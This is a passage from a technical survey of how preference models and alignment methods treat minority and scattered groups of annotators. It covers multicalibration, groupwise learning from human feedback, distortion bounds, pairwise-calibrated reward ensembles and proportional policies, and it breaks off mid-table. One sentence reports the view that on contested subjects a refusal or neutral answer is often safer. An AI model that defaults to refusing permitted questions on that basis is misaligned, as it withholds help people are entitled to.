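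Developers might want to predict how divided a group is as well as what it prefers on average. With binary choices, the average determines the variance, so a group that prefers *r* 80 percent of the time has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2. On a graded scale, groups with the same average can have different variances. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) shows that averages and quantiles can be multicalibrated but variance on its own can't.

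Even a perfect predictor of variance can look miscalibrated. Suppose half of a group always rates a response 0, the other half always rates it 1, and a recorded trait tells them apart. Given the trait, the correct variance for each person is zero. But the ratings of everyone with a predicted variance of zero, taken together, have a variance of 0.25. Predicting the average and the variance together solves the problem, because the two halves then have different predicted averages and are checked separately.

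### Why finding a violated group is hard

In each round, the algorithm searches for a cell with a large error. When the list of groups is short, a computer can quickly check every cell. For example, 4,520 groups and 20 bands of predicted values give 90,400 cells. But 30 yes-or-no traits give about 206 trillion groups, because each trait can be present, absent or ignored.

A faster search would have to find a violated group without checking them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this is as hard as weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts labels well without assuming that any rule in the class fits them perfectly. In the weak version, if some rule in the class is noticeably correlated with the labels, the learner has to return a rule that is also noticeably correlated with them, though perhaps less strongly.

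The search becomes a learning problem if we take the judgments with a certain predicted value and label each one with its error, *y* − *f*(*x*). If the model underestimates how often some group prefers *r*, membership in that group correlates with these labels, and a weak agnostic learner will find a rule that also correlates with them. The rule may not match any group on the list, but adjusting the predictions in its direction still lowers the squared error, so the termination argument still holds.

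Conversely, an efficient algorithm for multicalibration can be used to learn from an arbitrary set of labels. The learner treats the labels as outcomes and builds a predictor that is multicalibrated on the groups defined by the rules in the class. If one of those rules correlates with the labels, the sign of the predictions does too, unless a constant guess already works. Fast multicalibration for every possible dataset would therefore give fast agnostic learning, which computer scientists believe is impossible for many simple classes of rules.

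Kearns and colleagues prove a matching result for auditing, which means checking a finished classifier for violations of equal rates. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for every dataset, even if the groups are only combinations of yes-or-no traits. JR and EJR+, by contrast, are easy to audit by counting.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression to search for violated groups while training classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They approximately equalized false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of those attributes could define. Any violation that a heuristic search finds is real, but the search can miss others.

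### Multicalibration and language models in 2026

Most current applications predict whether a response is reliable. Fedorova and colleagues estimate the probability that an answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, is correct, and list groups of questions by topic. In their data, errors canceled out within one topic. Among computer security answers with predicted reliability of 70 to 80 percent, the average prediction was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent were right. But only 50 percent were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6 percent of the others.

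They therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four question-answering benchmarks, this lowered squared error by 4.5 to 15 percent compared with using topic groups alone. They also applied the method to detecting unsafe responses.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closer to reward modeling. It multicalibrates language models that judge pairs of answers, so the prediction is the probability that a human prefers the first answer. The groups reflect known biases of these judges, which may favor an answer because of its position, its length or the model family that produced it. On five benchmark datasets, the method reduced these biases and made the judges more accurate.

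The paper also examines groups that are not on the list. Its method works from a numerical summary of each comparison, and it can protect an unlisted group if that summary captures the pattern of the judge's errors. If the summary captures neither the errors nor the group, a constant prediction of 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated overall but off by as much as 0.5 for the group. Listing the group removes this problem. For minorities among annotators, this is a reason to list intersections of groups rather than rely on a model to discover them.

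None of the groups in that work consist of people. As of December 2026, no published paper appears to multicalibrate a reward model of human preferences over overlapping groups of people. Several come near it:

- *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the ordinary calibration of reward models, without groups of people.
- *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated judges to predict how preferences are distributed.
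- *PEBS* (2026) calibrates reward models separately for each rater.
- Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do cover overlapping groups of users, but their guarantee concerns the responses people receive and not the accuracy of predictions.

According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, the usual way to handle disagreement among annotators is to sort them into clusters by demographics or inferred preferences and fit a reward to each cluster.

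If the patching algorithm were applied to a reward model, the adjusted probabilities might not correspond to any set of scores. This problem doesn't arise when predicting whether an answer is correct. Suppose a reward model predicts that young rural people prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. Its scores then imply 0.84 for A over C. If a patch lowers the two 0.7 predictions to 0.4 and leaves the 0.84 unchanged, the model now predicts that most of the group prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. No scores can produce that cycle, so developers could no longer use the model to rank responses for this group.

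The developers could avoid this by adjusting the scores directly. If they give the model a separate adjustment for each response in each listed group and refit it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins within each group equal its actual number. The scores remain consistent, but this is a form of multiaccuracy, so predictions within a group can still be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

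## From correct predictions to the responses people receive

Multicalibration can cover D, whose 30 members want six different responses, because it doesn't require agreement. It is tempting to conclude that it protects scattered people. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The group is on the developers' list.
2. The predictor can see the traits that define the group.
3. The group's average tells the developers what its members want.
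4. Developers who know what people want will give it to them.

### Listing a group and seeing who belongs to it

The definition of multicalibration does not specify which groups to list. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out that the choice of groups is independent of the choice of calibration type. Two developers could therefore both truthfully call their models multicalibrated even if only one had listed young rural people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the guarantee may mean little even for a listed group if the data contain few examples from it.

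The predictor also needs information about who belongs to the group, because a model that doesn't take people's traits as input has to make the same prediction for everyone. If 80 percent of young rural people prefer response *r* to response *s* and only 20 percent of young urban people do, any single prediction is off by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of the two groups.

Such a predictor can still pass a multicalibration test if its errors cancel out across prompts. Listing each group separately for each pair of responses exposes the errors, but no predictor can correct them without access to the traits.

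*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among real annotators. The paper mainly studies the severity of cyberbullying, on which five annotators all agreed for only 4.1 percent of 9,553 Instagram comments. Those records don't identify the annotators, so the paper compares men and women on EPIC, a dataset in which annotators of known gender mark texts as ironic or not. Men found irony in 32.3 percent of cases and women in 30.4 percent, so a model that gets the pooled rate right is nearly right about both groups on average. But the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26 percent of the texts.

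The team trained one model on majority verdicts, calibrated its probabilities, and compared it with a model trained on the full split of labels. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted split and a group's actual split.

| Model | Error for men's labels | Error for women's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority verdicts | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
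| The same model after calibration | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained on the full split | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

Calibration lowered the error by about 0.07 for each group, and training on the full split lowered it slightly further. The gap between the groups didn't shrink, and the difference between 0.037 and 0.038 could easily be due to chance. The team calculated that last gap before rounding. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a shared model produces one distribution for each text, so it can't give different answers for men and women.

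This calibration was pooled, and the model never received the annotators' gender. The result therefore shows how much accuracy a predictor loses without access to a trait, which is different from a failure of multicalibration. Some of the gap may also be noise, because a group has a higher minimum error when it has fewer labels or its labels disagree more. Bisharat and colleagues caution that they tested only one division into two groups, on a low-stakes task.

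Even a predictor that had gender as an input and was calibrated for both men and women might be more useful for one group than the other. According to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, developers can make predictions equally trustworthy for arbitrary groups without making them less useful, but they can't always make predictions equally useful for every group without making some less trustworthy. For example, if women disagreed among themselves more than men did, in ways that no recorded trait explained, a calibrated prediction would be less informative about each woman than about each man.

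*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a reward model that receives the missing information, the set of values associated with an annotation. The model scores a text together with those values, then divides the difference between two scores by a temperature it learns for each value group. When the scores differ by 1, the model predicts that a group with a temperature of 0.5 will prefer the higher-scoring text 88 percent of the time, and a group with a temperature of 2 will do so 62 percent of the time. A positive temperature can strengthen or weaken a preference but can't reverse it. Groups with opposite views therefore need different scores, which the model can produce because its scores depend on the values.

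### Disagreement behind a correct average

A group's average may still poorly predict what any of its members want, even if the developers have listed the group and the predictor can identify its members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender that predicts the same low chance of repayment for everyone in a disadvantaged community. The prediction may be correct for the community as a whole, but it hurts the members who are likely to repay.

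An average can also be the same whether people hold opposite views or are each undecided, as in the pooled 70/30 split. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that when people hold opposite views, it helps to find out which view a particular person holds, but someone who is undecided may need more evidence.

Li and colleagues work out how much accuracy a single pooled prediction loses. Let *Y* be a person's choice, *B* the belief behind it and *G* a recorded label, such as a demographic group. If the label is related to the choice only through the belief, then for any given question

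$$I(Y;B) = I(Y;G) + I(Y;B \mid G).$$

Each *I* is the average improvement in log score from learning something about the person. The left side is the gain from learning the person's belief. On the right, the first term is the part of that gain the label provides, and the second is the rest, which comes from differences in belief among people with the same label.

In the population of 100, suppose everyone names one favorite response and all 45 members of M name a1. Learning each person's exact view improves the log score by 1.60 on average. Learning only whether someone belongs to M, B or D improves it by 1.07. The difference (0.54 before rounding) comes entirely from D, where six answers remain equally likely.

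Li and colleagues train a model to recover such hidden divisions. It lists the beliefs that people may bring to a question, estimates how common each belief is, and predicts how the people who hold it will answer. During training, Bayes' rule determines how much each observed choice counts toward each belief. Compared with the best alternative, the method reduced the mismatch between predicted and actual answers within labeled groups by up to 44 percent on opinion surveys and safety ratings, and by up to 12 percent on image benchmarks. In a synthetic test where raters followed four hidden rules, it identified the rules almost perfectly, even though only a tenth of the raters followed one of the rules and the labels matched the rules only 70 percent of the time.

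Developers might learn from a model like this that D contains six clusters, but not which cluster a user belongs to, because after training the model's only input is the question. It can also predict a minority that isn't in the data. For one painting, the model assigned 37 percent of viewers a belief that favored sadness, an emotion no annotator had chosen.

### Why correct predictions don't oblige anyone to act

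Calibration is mainly a guarantee to whoever makes decisions with the predictions. According to *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), it lets them choose the best action given the predictions and accurately estimate the loss that action will cause. The paper illustrates the limits of this guarantee with a medical provider who treats many patients. The supplier of the predictions gives the guarantee to the provider, who can't use it to promise each patient a low expected loss. With a reward model, the developers are in the provider's position and the users are in the patients'.

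Suppose the developers know exactly which responses each of the 100 people approves, and want to show everyone the same response. If they maximize average approval, they choose one of a1 to a4, which 45 people approve. They correctly predict that nobody in D will approve it and that it will leave 55 people without a response they approve, but these predictions don't change their choice.

The same predictions could help D under a different objective. If the developers can vary responses by group, they can give D's members one of the six responses that some of them want. Multicalibration makes this easier but doesn't require it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also treat helping a group as a separate decision. They accept that past discrimination may justify preferential treatment, and suggest studying how to apply corrective measures to a predictor that is already multicalibrated.

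### Measuring the welfare that comparisons lose

One way to close this gap is to make the guarantee about the responses people receive, which requires a measure of how well a policy serves them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and define welfare as people's average utility. A lottery assigns a fixed probability to each response. Distortion is the welfare of the best lottery, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, divided by the welfare of the learned policy. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the welfare the best lottery would give them.

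The system learns only from comparisons. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person with utilities *u*(A) and *u*(B) chooses A with probability σ(β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))). Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, and has nothing to do with the RLHF penalty of the same name. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

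$$c(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and about 5 at β = 10.

The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose β is 4 and 17 percent of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 83 percent value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority chooses its favorite over any alternative 98 percent of the time, and the majority chooses it 40 percent of the time, so overall it is chosen 50 percent of the time. Every comparison in the pooled data is therefore evenly split. The minority's favorite has a welfare of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other response, but it can't be identified from the data.

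Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF can do worse than *c*(β). RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee.

That guarantee concerns the whole population. In the earlier 70/30 case, suppose people get a utility of 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. NLHF always gives A, which gives a welfare of 0.7. No lottery can do better, so the distortion is 1, the best possible value, even though 30 percent of people get a utility of 0.

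### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), produces a policy that can give people different lotteries depending on their groups. It compares each group's welfare with what the group would get under the lottery that is best for it.

Developers could run NLHF separately on each group only if the groups didn't overlap. A young rural person belongs to the young, to rural people and to the whole population, but receives one response. With ten groups, solving a separate problem for every combination of memberships could mean 1,024 problems, each with only a fraction of the data.

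GLHF instead controls exploitability, which measures how badly a policy π could lose to a rival within a group *k*:

$$\text{Expl}_k(\pi) = \max_q\ \mathbb{E}_k\big[\Pr(q \text{ beats } \pi) - \Pr(\pi \text{ beats } q)\big].$$

The rival *q* can be any permitted lottery, but it must be the same for everyone in the group. If 70 percent of a group prefer A to B and the policy always gives B, a rival that always gives A wins by 0.7 − 0.3, so the exploitability is 0.4. If the policy always gives A, the exploitability is zero. It can be negative, because a policy that treats members differently can beat every fixed lottery.

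The algorithm keeps a specialist for each group, which consists of a lottery and a weight. It processes one user at a time:

1. It averages the lotteries of all the specialists whose groups contain the user, in proportion to their weights and current learning rates. This average is the current policy for that user.
2. It asks the user to compare two responses. In the version that Brodkey and colleagues call active sampling, the first comes from the current policy and the second is a random alternative.
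3. It gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one. If the policy had given the winner a probability of 0.1 and the loser 0.4, the scores are +0.8 and −0.2. With the two probabilities swapped, they are +0.2 and −0.8. A win by a rarely served response therefore counts for more.
4. Each specialist whose group contains the user shifts its lottery toward higher-scoring responses. Its weight rises if its own lottery would have scored better than the current policy, and falls if it would have scored worse.

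The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. The weights ensure that no specialist outperforms the shared policy by much within its own group, and the updates to the lotteries ensure that no fixed lottery outperforms the specialist by much. These two limits keep the policy's exploitability on group *k* below an error ε*ₖ* that shrinks as more of the group's members take part.

To turn this into a guarantee about welfare, Brodkey and colleagues use a method from Gölz and colleagues. They replace the curve σ with straight lines. For any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

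$$2\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - 1 \le 2\beta\,(Lu - \ell v), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the margin by which a response with utility *u* beats one with utility *v*. Let the rival be the group's best lottery, with welfare $W_k^*$. The policy loses to it by at most ε*ₖ*, so averaging over the group gives −ε*ₖ* ≤ 2β(*L* *Wₖ*(π) − ℓ $W_k^*$). Since *L*/ℓ equals *c*(β), this rearranges to

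$$W_k(\pi) \ge \frac{W_k^*}{c(\beta)} - \frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta}.$$

With enough data, every listed group therefore has a distortion of at most *c*(β), the best that anyone can guarantee in general.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. Let $\text{Res}_k$ be the difference between the average utility members would get if each received a personal favorite and the welfare of the group's best lottery. Then

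$$W_k(\pi) \ge W_k^* - \big(c(\beta)-1\big)\,\text{Res}_k - \frac{2c(\beta)\,\varepsilon_k}{\beta}.$$

$\text{Res}_k$ has two parts. One is the loss from disagreement within the group, since a single lottery can't give each member a different favorite. The other comes from requiring lotteries to stay close to the reference policy. If the members share a favorite and the policy can always give it to them, both parts are zero and the group's distortion approaches 1.

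The developers still have to name the groups in advance and know each user's memberships, both during training and in use. A group's average can also depend on members who belong to another group. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second type serves half of each group but only a third of the population.

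### Tests on coffee and on synthetic ratings

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a survey in which people rated four coffees, and on synthetic ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" In both studies, they treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per training respondent. They then measured welfare on respondents the algorithm hadn't seen, and repeated the procedure over 100 splits of the data. Worst-group distortion is the highest distortion among the listed groups in each run, averaged over the runs.

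| Policy | Coffee | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Uniform lottery, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| GLHF with the whole population as its only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |

The coffee study used 3,369 respondents. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 1 to 4, parents, and people who work mainly from home. The team chose these groups by judgment after exploring the data, partly because the preferences of the older, female and less expert groups conflicted with those of respondents overall in a separate sample.

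Both methods that learned a single lottery for everyone had higher worst-group distortion than serving the four coffees at random. They raised average welfare but lowered it for several subgroups. GLHF avoided this and also did slightly better than NLHF for the whole population. Serving the coffees at random requires no learning, yet it achieved about four fifths of GLHF's reduction in worst-group distortion relative to NLHF.

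A uniform lottery did much worse in the synthetic study, partly because two of the six answers were false. The ratings came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which played 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. It rated each answer separately. The team then shuffled the ratings within each persona and combined them into 1,664 artificial respondents, set some aside for choosing groups, and used the remaining 1,497. These figures therefore measure how well GLHF handles differences among prompted personas, not human preferences.

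In these tests the higher-rated response always won, which corresponds to an infinite β. That makes *c*(β) infinite too, so the theory gives no guarantee. GLHF's advantage persisted with noisy comparisons. At β = 4, worst-group distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF in the coffee study, and 1.06 and 1.32 in the synthetic study.

The results depend on treating each step on the rating scale as an equal gain in utility, and the lowest rating as zero. Brodkey and colleagues didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership, so the tests show the value of knowing people's groups more than the value of this algorithm. Apart from the whole population, both studies defined every group by one trait, so neither tested a group like D, which can be identified only by a combination of traits.

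### What D's members can expect

Suppose the developers list D and know who belongs to it. Each member gets a utility of 1 from their own cluster's response and 0 from any other response, and the policy may use any lottery over responses. Always giving d1 serves five of the 30 members, so welfare is 1/6. Any mixture of d1 to d6 gives the same welfare, and no lottery gives more.

A policy that always gives D's members d1 therefore has a distortion of 1. Its exploitability is zero, because the other five clusters' responses tie with d1 on average and everything else loses to it. Under the guarantee this is a perfect result, though 25 of the 30 people get nothing they want. Drawing one of the six responses at random would give everyone an equal chance of getting what they want, but the two policies score equally well under the guarantee. The guarantee also permits worse policies, since at β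 = 4 it ensures a welfare of only 0.08, even with unlimited data.

More information about D's members would help them. If occupation separates the six clusters, as in the earlier example, the developers can list each occupation as a group. The people in each group then share a favorite response, and with enough data D's welfare approaches 1, six times its welfare under its best lottery. Without such a trait, no policy that gives each person one response can raise D's welfare above 1/6, because the system can't tell D's members apart.

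In the variant where all 30 members want d, the best lottery has a welfare of 1 and $\text{Res}_k$ is zero, so the guaranteed welfare also approaches 1. For the original D, $\text{Res}_k$ is 5/6, and the stronger guarantee falls below zero at β = 4, which makes it useless. The next table covers the cases in between, assuming that β is 4, data are unlimited and each person wants only one response. For each case, it uses the higher of the two guarantees.

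| Share of the group that wants its most popular response | Guaranteed welfare | Guaranteed welfare as a share of the best lottery's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.79 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.59 | 73% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.24 | 48% |
| 17% (the original D) | 0.08 | 48% |

Under GLHF, disagreement within a group reduces the welfare of the best lottery, which is the group's benchmark, and can also reduce the share of that benchmark the group is guaranteed. The proportional axioms, by contrast, apply only to groups whose members agree enough. If 19 of D's 30 members want the same response, justified representation guarantees them nothing, but a twentieth would entitle them to a place on the slate. Under GLHF, the twentieth person raises D's guaranteed welfare from 0.31 to 0.32.

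## Matching vote shares without naming any group

Multicalibration and GLHF help a minority only if the developers list it and know who belongs to it. JR needs no list but protects only groups whose members agree. Pairwise calibration, which Halpern and colleagues introduced in 2025, matches the weights of several reward functions to people's votes and requires neither a list of groups nor agreement within them. Developers need only the vote count for each comparison and can discard the record of who voted.

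### How a few functions can match everyone's votes

For a prompt *x* and two responses, let *p*\* be the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. An ensemble consists of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that sum to one. Its predicted share, $\hat p$, is the total weight of the functions that score $y_1$ higher than $y_2$. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

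$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that the starting model produces.

An ensemble can match votes that no single set of scores can, such as the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three functions that rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, each with a weight of one third, reproduce all three shares. No ensemble could match majorities of three quarters, because those shares add up to 2.25. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so an ensemble's shares can add up to at most 2.

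With more responses, it becomes hard to tell which tables of vote shares an ensemble can match. Halpern and colleagues consider one prompt with *m* responses and assume that the developers know every share exactly. If the shares come from real rankings, *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough to match them perfectly. For ten responses, that is 46 functions. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find them. Such an algorithm could also be used to test whether a given table could come from any population of rankings. Repeated tests would then solve the NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

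An approximate match takes far fewer functions than an exact one. The proof draws *k* people at random and gives each person's reward function a weight of 1/*k*. For any pair, the ensemble's share has a variance of *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). The expected average error over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4*k*), so at least one draw has an average error that small. This means 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01 and 100 for 0.0025, however large the population is. The proof shows that a small ensemble exists, but developers can't build one this way because they never see anyone's full reward function.

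A possible weakness is also that the bound on average error holds even when the random draw leaves out a small group entirely. A draw of 25 people has about a 28 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population.

### Training the functions one at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares, whereas many developers would use only the majority verdict. They then compute the residual for each pair, which is the true share minus the ensemble's prediction, and train the next function on the residuals while keeping the earlier functions fixed. After each addition, they recompute the weight of every function in the ensemble.

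In the 70/30 case, the first function ranks A above B, so the ensemble predicts 1, but the true share is 0.7. If the data list A first, the residual is −0.3. During training, the second function's output for this pair must lie between 0 and 1, so it gets closest to −0.3 by preferring B. Weighting the two functions 0.7 and 0.3 then matches the split. Each added function requires another round of fine-tuning, and the developers can stop adding functions when the error on held-out data stops falling.

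The team tested the method on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators | Average judgments per pair | Average share choosing the majority response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | Crowdworkers and experts | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

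They trained up to eight functions per dataset, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and compared them with an ideal single function that always matches the majority preference. On all four datasets, two to four trained functions had a lower error than this ideal, and the gains tapered off at around six.

The benchmark is easy to beat because a function that only ranks responses must predict 0 or 1. On a 70/30 pair, its squared error is 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 0.7 with no error. The advantage of an ensemble is that developers can train a separate policy on each function, which keeps the preferences of the 30 percent from being lost during optimization.

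The errors are also hard to interpret when each pair has few annotators. If a pair truly splits 70/30 and four people judge it, even a perfect ensemble has an average error of 0.21/4, or about 0.05, because four votes can't split 70/30. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error. Comparisons between ensembles are therefore unbiased, but the noise makes it hard to tell how close any of them is to the true shares.

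To check that the functions differed, the team had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between pairs of functions ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 for Reddit TL;DR. The selected responses differed less in content. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the five functions that the team displayed all selected cautious, neutral answers that varied in emphasis and length. One model had written all the candidates, so a person who wanted a firm yes or no may not have had one to choose.

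### What pairs of responses can't reveal

Suppose people rank three responses, a, b and c, and all six possible rankings are equally common, so people split evenly on every pair. An ensemble that gives half its weight to a function ranking them abc and half to one ranking them cba matches every pairwise vote share exactly. Yet a third of the people put b first, and neither function does. A policy trained on the first function gives a, and one trained on the second gives c, so people who rank b first get at best their second choice.

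No training method can fix this from the same data, because a population in which half the people rank the responses abc and half rank them cba produces the same even splits, even though nobody in it puts b first. Developers would have to ask people for rankings, or for the best of several responses. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee that the share of functions ranking a response first matches the share of people who do. *Calibrated Preference Learning* proves more generally that, for models that predict rankings, calibration on parts of a ranking, including pairs, doesn't imply calibration on the top places, or vice versa.

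The same case shows that pairwise calibration doesn't imply JR. Suppose the ensemble has four equally weighted functions, two that rank the responses abc and two that rank them cba. If each function contributes its favorite to a slate of four, the slate is a, a, c, c. The quota is a quarter of the population, and a third of people want b. If people approve only their favorite, JR requires the slate to include b, but this slate doesn't, even though the ensemble is perfectly calibrated.

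Another ensemble of four, with the rankings abc, cba, bac and cab, would have served them. It also splits every pair evenly, and its members' favorites are a, c, b and c. Both ensembles have the same calibration error, so a developer who looks only at calibration error has no reason to prefer this one.

Scattered minorities can gain or lose in the same way. Suppose D's 30 members all rank d1 to d6 above everything else, agree on the order of the remaining responses, and split evenly over every pair among the six. One way to match their votes is to give each of the six clusters its own function with a weight of 0.05. Another is to use two functions with a weight of 0.15 each, which rank d1 to d6 in opposite orders. The top responses of the six functions include every cluster's favorite, while those of the two functions include the favorites of only two clusters, or ten people. The other 20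 would still prefer either of those two responses to anything the majority wants. Both methods do more for D than EJR+ requires, but as with the people who want b, a perfect match on pairs doesn't ensure that any function puts a group's favorite first.

### How small a bloc can disappear

Calibration error is an average of squared differences, so ignoring a small group adds little to it. Suppose a bloc with a share *s* of the population opposes everyone else on every pair, and the others all agree with one another. An ensemble that contains only the majority's function predicts 1 where the true share is 1 − *s*, so its error is *s*². A tolerance of 0.0025 therefore lets developers ignore 5 percent of people completely, and a tolerance of 0.01 lets them ignore 10 percent.

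Ignoring a larger bloc can also add little error if the bloc differs from the majority on only a few questions. Ignoring a bloc of 20 percent that opposes everyone else on one pair in 16 and agrees on the rest adds 0.2²/16, which is again 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues chose squared error for mathematical convenience and note that absolute error would also work. With absolute error, ignoring the 5 percent bloc would add 0.05 instead of 0.0025. Under both measures, the added error shrinks with the size of the bloc, whereas multicalibration measures error within a listed group, where the error would be total.

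Developers may also remove a bloc on purpose. Halpern and colleagues want to be able to prune extreme functions because these "could endorse behaviors most annotators would strongly reject". They give each function a disagreement score, the probability that it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. A function is an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest possible score, plus a margin of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that for any β of at least 2, outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight in an ε-calibrated ensemble. Without them, the error is at most

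$$\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose an ensemble matches the population exactly, with a weight of 0.95 on the majority's function and 0.05 on the fully opposed bloc's. The majority's function scores 0.05 and the bloc's scores 0.95, which is 19 times as high. The bloc's function is therefore an outlier for any β below 19. In general, a fully opposed bloc is an outlier in such an ensemble if its share is below 1/(β + 1).

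The pruning procedure in the proof can remove functions that are not outliers under this definition. It sorts the functions by their distance from the ensemble's predictions and removes the farthest ones, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1). At β = 10, it would remove a fully opposed bloc of up to 11 percent, although such a bloc is an outlier only below 9 percent.

A bloc's function is less likely to be an outlier when people also disagree a lot on other pairs. Suppose the 5 percent bloc opposes everyone else on only one pair in ten, and the population splits 80/20 on the other nine for unrelated reasons. If the bloc's function sides with the 80 percent on those nine, its score is 0.275, and the lowest possible score is 0.185. The ratio is about 1.5, so the function isn't an outlier at any β the theorem allows.

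The score depends on how often a function disagrees with people, whatever the disagreement is about, so a bloc that wants dangerous instructions could score the same as one that wants unfashionable poetry. Pruning that excludes the first bloc risks excluding the second as well. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the spread of opinion.

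### Estimating group shares from comparisons

A person whose favorite is b prefers b in every comparison that includes it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use this to limit how large each group of people with the same favorite can be. If $w_i$ is the share of people who rank response *i* first, then

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j),$$

where $P(i \succ j)$ is the share who prefer *i* to *j*. If some response beats *i* by 80 to 20, for example, then at most 20 percent of people can have *i* as their favorite.

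Their policy gives each response a probability equal to its upper limit $u_i$ divided by the sum of all the limits. This achieves what they call population-proportional alignment (PPA), which means that every response gets at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is one divided by the sum of the limits. Developers can compute α from the comparisons. In the 70/30 case the limits are 0.7 and 0.3, so α is 1 and the policy reproduces the split exactly.

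With a, b and c and even splits on every pair, each limit is one half, so the policy gives each response a third of the time. The people who want b now get their share. But if half the population ranked the responses abc and half cba, b would still get a third even though nobody ranked it first, and a and c would each get two thirds of their share. Kim and colleagues prove that methods using only comparisons can't avoid this loss. With *M* responses, no such method can guarantee an α above 2/*M* for every population, which is 0.67 for three responses and 0.1 for 20.

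PPA is one of four axioms that the policy satisfies. Two others require that ranking a response higher never lowers its probability, and that a response never gets a lower probability than one that everybody ranks below it. The fourth limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under this policy, a group with share *w* can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2, so a group of 20 percent can reach at most 60 percent. Standard RLHF has no such limit. In one of the paper's examples, 45 percent of people want a response that narrowly loses on Borda score. If they falsely rank the winner last, their favorite wins every time.

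The policy needs no quota, so it covers each of D's clusters of five. How much they receive depends on the second choices of D's members. In the table below, everyone ranks a1 first among a1 to a4, all of M ranks a1 first overall, and M and B both rank D's responses last. The population splits evenly over each pair of D's responses.

| Group | Share of people | Share of responses if D's members prefer one another's favorites to a1 and b, and b to a1 | Share of responses if D's members prefer a1 and then b to one another's favorites |
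|---|---|---|---|
| M | 45% | 16% | 58% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 19% |
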